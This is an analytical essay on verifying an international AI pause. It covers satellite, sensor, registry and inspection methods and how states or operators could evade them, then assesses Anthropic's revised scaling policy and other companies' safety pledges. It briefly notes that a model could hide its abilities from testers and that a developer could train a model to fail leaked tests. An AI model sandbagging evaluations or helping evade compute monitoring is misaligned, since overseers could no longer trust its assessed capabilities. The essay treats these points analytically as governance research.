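Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and might cover only 2,000 square metres, but it has the cooling towers of a much bigger building. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Analysts can also look for unusual power use, but a 10-megawatt data centre's power use resembles that of a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. Inspectors then have to visit the suspicious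 sites, and might have to check that aluminium smelters have not been converted into data centres.

A larger hidden site could also break a limit sooner. The times below use the computing speed that MIRI assumes for an H100.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Substations and very large cooling plant |
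| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Cooling towers on a small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

The sites that are hardest to find are currently too slow to train a frontier model in any useful time, but better algorithms would change this. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, then in three years 1,000 chips could take about six weeks to train a model that matches one needing 10²⁶ FLOP today.

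A state trying to hide a site could also conceal it better than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be hard to hide. They admit that their figure for what satellites can find rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may see more.

Even if nobody hid them, rounding up the small clusters would take a long time. MIRI's draft allows 120 days, but under the expected timeline in its appendix, clusters of about 16 H100s would not be registered until the second year.

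### Keeping track of new chips

New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three companies make the memory. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until someone installs it in a monitored data centre. If inspectors lost track of what a factory was producing, the parties could stop production there.

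No such registry exists between rivals, and China would have to admit inspectors to the factories that make Huawei's chips. But a secret factory for frontier chips is not a realistic worry yet, because it would be far larger and more complicated than the data centre it supplied.

Manufacturers could also issue firmware (the software built into a chip) that reports where the chip is. MIRI's researchers treat this as a supplement, since owners can decline the update and a determined state could probably defeat it.

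### Telling training from everyday use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical approaches. Built-in security features can log a chip's work, devices on the network can copy the traffic between chips, and sensors can measure physical signs such as power use.

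Power use is an imperfect sign of AI training because a climate simulation also draws a lot of electricity for a long time, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Finer measurements help. In two 2026 studies, classifiers recognised training from the current a chip draws or from the chip's own readings, with 97 and 98 percent accuracy. But against some disguises the classifiers had not been trained on, detection fell to 43 percent in one study and to between 48 and 88 percent in the other. An extra test raised the second study's rate to at least 98 percent.

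Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector to recognize permitted work and flag everything else, rather than to recognize forbidden work. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle, answering questions or training. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds.

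These are impressive results for a first test, but they come from one chip running a very small model. The detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre had that rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

An operator could also sabotage the method during setup. The inspector sets the alarm level from a recording of permitted work on the operator's own chip. When Kimpson slipped about 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of that recording, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who checked only those two things would have thought it was working.

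Even a perfect detector would leave some questions open. In reinforcement learning, a model alternates between short updates and long stretches of generating answers, which look like everyday use. And a company that uses a finished model to do AI research may not be training anything. To verify a pause that covers such research, states would need to know what the chips are working on.

Inspectors could check an operator's records of its computing jobs by rerunning some of them. The operator stores a cryptographic commitment for each job, a short string that reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone altered it. Later, the inspectors choose jobs at random, and the operator supplies the original code and data. If 2 percent of 10,000 job records are false, rerunning 150 of them gives a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one. The declared jobs also have to add up to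 roughly as much computing as the sensors indicate, or the operator could hide jobs by not declaring them.

Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, such as code and data designed to pass a partial rerun. They expect states to be able to evade the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers have begun working on these problems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot of network taps and reruns on a rack of H200s, and a testbed at Lucid Computing where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both the failures and the successes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) moves the check to the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors do not have to monitor each chip.

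### Checking without exposing secrets

An inspector who can see what a chip is doing might also see a company's algorithms or a military's plans. Each side will suspect the other's inspectors of spying, and a network tap would be a good place to hide surveillance equipment.

Harack (2026) thinks in *AI Verification* that software can do much of the inspection instead. Both sides read a test program line by line, then the program runs on the private data and reveals only the result. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Such tests can use confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it.

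Harack considers this good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist the United States or China. Neither side can fully inspect a modern chip for hidden functions without destroying it. One answer is to build the monitoring devices from older, simpler chips that both sides can examine or make together. Another is a neutral data centre, which nobody has built. Both governments would build and guard it, and use it to run tests on data that neither could copy.

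In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Off-chip devices might be ready after several months of focused work. New security features inside chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock.

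MIRI's researchers think their halt could work at once. They would give inspectors continuous physical access, whereas Harack and colleagues want checks that protect even very sensitive secrets, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the chips switched off. Checking that a data centre is off is much easier than checking that it uses only 15 percent of its computing to make models more capable, so a strict halt needs less new technology than a slowdown.

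### People who might talk

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and governments have used both in other fields. Baker and colleagues consider them the methods closest to being ready, but can't say how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 percent chance of revealing it each year. If they act independently, a project with 200 people has an 87 percent chance of exposure within a year, but one with 20 people has only an 18 percent chance, just below the 20 percent needed in the first example. A government would also try to lower each person's chance of talking by choosing loyal people and threatening them with prison. As AI models take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who could talk.

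The methods are at very different stages.

| Method | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Unreliable below about 10,000 H100s |
| Sales and ownership records | In use but incomplete | Smuggled chips |
| Registry of new chips | Proposed | Needs access to factories in rival states |
| Firmware that reports location | Proposed | Owners can refuse it |
| Confidential computing | Commercially available | May not resist a major power |
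| Current sensors | Laboratory prototype | An operator can corrupt the first recording |
| Network taps and reruns | Pilot on one rack | Faked code and data |
| Neutral data centre | Proposed | Both sides have to trust the building |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | In use in other fields | Small, loyal teams |

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western authors, also finds that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

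### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Companies could start on some of this before any treaty. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that each frontier company regularly report how it divides its computing power among AI research, safety research, serving customers and other uses. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support.

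The auditors would check that the computing they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no hidden computing. The second check leaves little room for error. If auditors could account for all but 5 percent of a company's million H100s, the missing 50,000 could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, depends on these disclosures, because a company can use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule. For example, if a waiting period bars Heron, the imaginary model, from helping with research for 90 days, auditors have to know that none of the company's internal chips are running it. They also have to make sure that the company isn't using the version of Heron it sells to customers, or a rival's new model, for the same work. Rules that require safeguards have the same problem, since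 a company could run a model without them on hidden chips.

Delaying only large training runs, which are easier to spot, might avoid some of these problems. But researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay, and Lifland warns of a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumed. China might also steal these improvements before then.

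The argument is convincing for limits on what happens inside a company. It doesn't apply to a ban on releasing a model, because anyone can see whether a product is on sale. The disclosures would also do little to reassure Beijing if the American government chose the auditors. Rival states would both have to accept the auditors, and each would still have to search the other's territory for computers that no declared company owned.

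### Scattered chips and secret algorithms

A state that could not hide 10,000 chips in one place might put 1,000 in each of ten buildings that look like ordinary businesses. Training across distant sites used to be very inefficient, but Harack and colleagues advise treaty designers to assume that the loss of efficiency will soon be small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports that classifiers become less accurate when a developer spreads training over several cloud providers.

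A cheat that scatters its chips across ten sites gives inspectors more places to find. If each site has a 10 percent chance of discovery, inspectors have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. The sites also have to exchange data, which intelligence agencies could intercept. But finding one site may not lead inspectors to the other nine, and the owner could plausibly claim that the 1,000 chips found there belong to a small private business that forgot to register.

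Research on algorithms is even harder to check. A few people with a modest number of chips can test an idea, and the result fits on a memory stick. Besides interviews and intelligence, MIRI's draft has one physical check on its research ban. Inspectors of the medium-sized training runs it permits would look for unfamiliar methods as evidence of forbidden research. A careful state would keep its best methods out of those runs and could save them until it was ready to leave the treaty. A limit on chips that had seemed safe would then turn out to be far too high.

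The weakest point in any long halt between rivals is probably the difficulty of tracking research. Inspectors can count chips and watch factories for decades, but they have no comparable way to measure what the other side's researchers have learned.

### Triggers that rivals can verify

A compute limit is the easiest trigger to verify because inspectors don't need to see the model. If they know that a site has 10,000 H100s and that these ran for one day, either side can calculate that the site cannot have done much more than 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever it was working on. The remaining uncertainty is whether there are chips the inspectors haven't found.

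Checking compliance with a capability threshold requires access to the model itself. Testers from the rival state would have to know that they had the newest version, because a state that wanted to avoid a pause would have reason to give them an older one. Cryptographic commitments made during training could show that the tested model came from the declared training run. The testers would also need to keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions beforehand could train the model to fail them. A neutral data centre could keep both the model and the test private, but it would not stop a model from hiding its abilities.

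To check a risk threshold, the rival would also have to inspect the developer's safeguards. Incidents are easier to verify when they hurt outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face did. If an incident stays inside a company, even the company's own staff may not notice it for months. The only warning sign on Wagman's list that a rival could see from outside is unusual growth in computing, and it could see that only roughly. To learn how much AI research a company's models were doing, it would need the company's internal records.

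Governments could combine the two kinds of trigger. Any training run above a compute limit would have to stop unless the other side's testers had examined the model and found no forbidden capability. A state that refused access would have to stop even if no one had caught it cheating. Nuclear non-proliferation rules are similar in that a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, as Baker and colleagues note.

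## Have companies kept their pledges?

Governments would need sensors and inspectors to check each other's data centres, but companies usually publish their pledges, so anyone can compare them with what the companies do. Some companies have plainly broken their pledges. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team, which OpenAI had by then disbanded, had never received close to that much.

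Pledges to pause are harder to assess. A company can rewrite its pledge before it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Or the condition for pausing may never arise, so nobody learns whether the company would have stopped.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

Until February, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a "public commitment" not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. Under version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a danger threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. This version still let Anthropic first try to "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" by other means if it lacked the required safeguards.

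Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't good enough | Don't train or deploy the model | Explain in a Risk Report why going ahead is justified |
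| Security against theft by states | Required once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | A model could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Written case that the model won't pursue harmful goals | Required at that threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
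| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt stronger ones |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including its filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It also took on new duties to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks, and to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on how the risks compare with those of rivals' models, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

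A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". The company has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters and compared it with outsiders who are rewarded for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic, which both set this goal and judged whether it had been met, declared it complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

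### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It added in the announcement that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

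Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous would struggle to persuade others. Governments had also been slow to act, and the American debate about AI had turned towards competitiveness.

Anthropic's last reason was that it might not be able to meet its highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes five levels of security for model weights and calls the fifth "currently not possible". But the next security standard in the old policy corresponded to RAND's fourth level, so the quotation doesn't show that meeting it was impossible. It would still have been difficult and expensive.

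*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mentions another problem with the old policy. If crossing a threshold may force a company to pause, the company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed one. A company that can continue anyway may be more honest about the danger. This is an advantage, but an honest report that a model is too dangerous is of limited use if the company still releases the model.

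### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Many people had thought the pledge was binding, and some accused Anthropic of letting them believe this. Critics also asked why Anthropic had not written in the pledge that it depended on what rivals did, if that had always been the case.

Williams and Freund are less troubled, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also argue that the pledge was always conditional, since a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without similar ones. Their description fits the policy from October 2024 but not the 2023 version, which made an exception only for an extreme emergency. Anyone who relied on the original text had good reason to expect Anthropic to pause even if its rivals did not.

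Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and say why. They prefer the last, because using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They first reacted negatively to the new policy but became more positive after reading it closely, mainly because of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

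The timing is somewhat suspicious. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 removed the first threshold for automated research, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. But crossing it would probably not have forced a pause. The policy required a level of security that Anthropic had adopted in May 2025, and a written case about the risk of harmful goals, for which the company's sabotage reports were a good start. The expensive requirements came at the next threshold.

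Anthropic had also loosened a requirement earlier, around the time it had to meet it. In May 2025, the same month it first put its stricter security standard into effect, it amended the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of customers was the greater danger, which may well be right.

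Anthropic rewrote its pledge in public and is not known to have trained or released a model that the old text prohibited. That is better than ignoring the pledge. But people value a promise to pause because they expect it to hold when pausing would hurt the company, and it gives them little assurance if the company can withdraw it shortly before then.

### What Anthropic still promises if it is ahead

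The new policy keeps part of the commitment to delay, in an appendix on competitors. This part applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, belongs to Anthropic and is about to reach that level.

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a model like Heron | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
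| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

If one careless rival is a month behind, Anthropic has no significant lead and not every rival is being careful, so neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic gave this kind of race as its reason for changing the policy. Such races also seem to be normal, since Amodei has said that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted by StanislavKrym). The second promise is even less likely to take effect, because Anthropic would need strong evidence about every competitor, and a single secretive company could prevent that.

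### Later versions and the November threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the latest on 2 December.

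Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In the company's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally increase AI's "effective" scale ninefold in a year. Twice that rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase.

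In November, Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traces the decision through the company's filings for its stock market listing. In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November, it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

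Anthropic's current policy doesn't require a pause at this threshold. The company plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed records of its AI development, systematically check its models' behaviour, and write reports that outsiders can review.

The old policy might have required much more. Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatically faster progress, and Anthropic would have needed at least enough security to prevent theft by states before going beyond it. The threshold applied to individual models, and Anthropic does not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, has met the current version of the threshold. But it calls that judgement "uncertain", and the old policy required it to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic might therefore have had to strengthen its security greatly or stop, less than nine months after it dropped the pledge.

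The Risk Reports, which were supposed to make up for the lost pledge, have been less informative than they could be. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of the private figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold for a doubling. The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to doubling its speed.

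### What Anthropic did in the autumn

As far as is known, Anthropic has held back more since dropping its pledge than it did while the pledge was in force. On 30 November, Amodei announced several restrictions, including a delay to pretraining. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

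Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), this hold will last until the company's filters against misuse improve, and it has already delayed some launches. Dozens of technical staff had moved from making models more capable to working on alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. The staff moves may be the most lasting of these measures, because people can't all return to their old projects quickly.

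Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the 14-day waiting period as a small first step towards a legal speed limit. After the 14 days, Anthropic's researchers are free to use a new model to improve later ones.

These steps are hard to reconcile with the argument Anthropic made in February. If a careful company makes the world less safe by pausing alone, it is unclear why it should delay its next model alone. The best answer is probably that the delay is short. A company three months ahead of its rivals would keep about half its lead after a six-week delay. It can also end the delay early if a rival catches up, whereas the old pledge might have kept it waiting for years. Amodei still opposes a general pause, and forecasters expect his company's delay to have only a small effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

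Williams and Freund argued that if competition was the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so. In June, Quartz (2026) reported, it called for a coordinated way for governments and leading developers to slow or temporarily pause development, and in November Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit. But the draft bill that leaked in October was much weaker than either proposal, so the company's lobbying has been inconsistent.

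OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz. Its clearest slowdown came in August, when it held back parts of its work on Astra. That was before either of Amodei's essays on pacing. In October it proposed collective action with government support, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind was not obviously slowing down either. Constantin notes that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

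### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has kept Amodei's September promise to admit embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as its employees. Amodei writes that the evaluators have started work and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates what outsiders can learn with so much access. After studying internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought help from AI was a large part of the reason.

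METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This concern is sensible because a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help its rivals do the same. But the public now has to trust METR on much of what it found. That is still better than having to trust Anthropic, because METR has less to lose from an unwelcome result and had reserved the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something.

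Evaluators could make it much harder for a company to break a pledge in secret, but they can't stop it from rewriting the pledge or force it to pause.

### How the rest of the industry scores

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in March 2026. Twenty companies had signed, so by that count at least eight had broken that promise.

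Most systematic studies measure what companies have written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was that companies did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause.

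The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI safety, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or worse. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. These grades depend on the experts' judgement and predate Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions in 2026.

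The best direct study of whether companies do what they promise covers an earlier set of pledges, made to the Biden administration. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on those pledges. The average was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers relied on public information, so a company with good security that it never described would also have scored zero.

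None of these figures shows whether a company would pause. The signatories' central promise in Seoul was that they would not develop a model at all if nothing could keep its risk tolerable. No signatory is known to have declared that it was in that position. OpenAI came closest with Astra, but decided its safeguards were good enough. The promise is therefore untested, and may remain so as long as each company decides for itself what risk is tolerable.

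### What the law can enforce

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) gives some pledges legal force. According to a Lawfare article, this law and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under SB 53, large developers must follow their published frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are doing so. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

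The California law punishes a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so a promise made only in the RSP may not be enforceable under the law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law that would go further by requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators.

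Whether a company has kept a pledge can depend on how the pledge is worded, as the first serious accusation under SB 53 shows. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied.

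Federal consumer protection law is broader, since it prohibits deceptive business practices of any kind. A company that told customers it had safeguards when it didn't could break this law. An abandoned pledge to pause is a harder case, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to show that the pledge was misleading and likely to matter to customers, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker has pledged to pause development.

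A company can still face legal action after publishing a new policy. In 2004, the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information and then changed its privacy policy to allow sharing. Those customers had already handed over their information under the old promise, whereas Anthropic's customers gave up nothing comparable in return for its pledge to pause.

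The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order that makes a promise binding, then seek fines if the company breaks the order. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI and had asked about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The investigation could lead to such orders, but the subpoenas don't establish that either company did anything wrong.

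### Pressure from investors and employees

Shareholders can now also sue Anthropic over material misstatements in its prospectus, which may be why its clearest statement about the November threshold appeared in a stock market filing. In the same series of public filings, Anthropic first warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later admitted that this had already happened.

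Securities law requires companies to describe risks but not to reduce them. Shareholders might push a company to go faster, though Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, according to ABC News. One day's trading is weak evidence of what investors will accept, especially for a stock that had been on the market for less than two weeks.

Employees are better placed to notice a broken pledge. Anthropic's policy lets most of them read the unredacted Risk Reports and report violations anonymously, and it protects their right to raise safety concerns after they leave. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox's report.

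Companies also compete for researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says those companies often become interested in the same practices. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Employees could use the same influence to defend a pledge to pause, but a threat to leave is less persuasive when no rival has made a stronger pledge.

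## Would states join a pause and stay in it?

A company that abandons a pledge may have to answer to a regulator, its shareholders or its own staff. Nobody has that kind of authority over the United States or China. Each would join a pause and stay in it only while its leaders thought restraint served the country better than racing.

### When racing is the best choice

The table below gives each outcome a value for each country, on an invented scale. The American value comes first in each pair.

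| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **United States races** | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by racing and 6 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and nothing by pausing. Racing is better either way, and China is in the same position, so both race and get 4 instead of the 6 they would get if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Martin saw between AI companies. More trust would not help, because a government certain that its rival would pause would still do better by racing.

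Suppose instead that both governments fear a catastrophe that would cost each of them 100, whichever country caused it. They put the chance at 5 percent if one country races and 8 percent if both do. Subtracting the expected loss gives these values:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 6, 6 | −5, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, −5 | −4, −4 |

Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, because it brings −4 and pausing brings −5. But against a rival that pauses, racing now brings 5 and pausing brings 6, so each government prefers to pause as long as the other does.

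Whether a government would choose to pause depends on whether it believes that winning the race would itself be dangerous. With these values, it has to put the chance of catastrophe from racing alone above 4 percent for pausing to be the better choice. Fear of the other country's AI has the opposite effect, because it gives the government a reason to try to win.

A government might also think the real danger is haste, and put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent if it races alone and 8 percent if both countries race. It would most like to race alone, but would pause if it were sure its rival never would. Two governments that think this way each have a reason to seem as unwilling to pause as possible.

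The value of winning matters too. If the loser would catch up within months, winning might be worth 5 instead of 10, and a state would do better to match its rival's restraint even with no risk of catastrophe. If winning meant permanent military dominance and was worth 50, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 44 percent for matching restraint to be the better choice.

The more a government fears catastrophe, the less it needs to trust its rival. In the example with a 5 percent risk, pausing is the better bet only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to pause. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent with one country racing and 13 percent with both, that threshold drops to about 14 percent. But both governments have to be afraid. If China sees no risk of catastrophe, it will race whatever the United States does, and an American government that knows this will race too.

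### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments each at first suspected that a slowdown was a trick to help the other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and Chinese-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States.

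Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit on 23 September. The next day, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic of their talks but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

The visit produced a regular dialogue between the two governments on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and an agreement to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Before the summit, officials meeting in New York had discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but quoted a Chinese analyst who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts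 could make the relationship more durable.

A government could use a hotline to report an incident that would trigger a pause, such as a swarm of AI agents attacking foreign computers. But the published wording does not define an incident or require either government to report one. MIRI puts secure communication lines in the second stage of its six-stage path to a halt, before anyone negotiates limits on training.

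Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

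Trump and Xi were more specific about weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two presidents agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This was probably an easy promise to make, because neither president wants a machine to start a war without his approval and neither country has to stop building anything. Compliance would be hard to verify, but a government has little reason to cheat.

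A limit on training is much less attractive to both. Bessent also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

### What the two governments want

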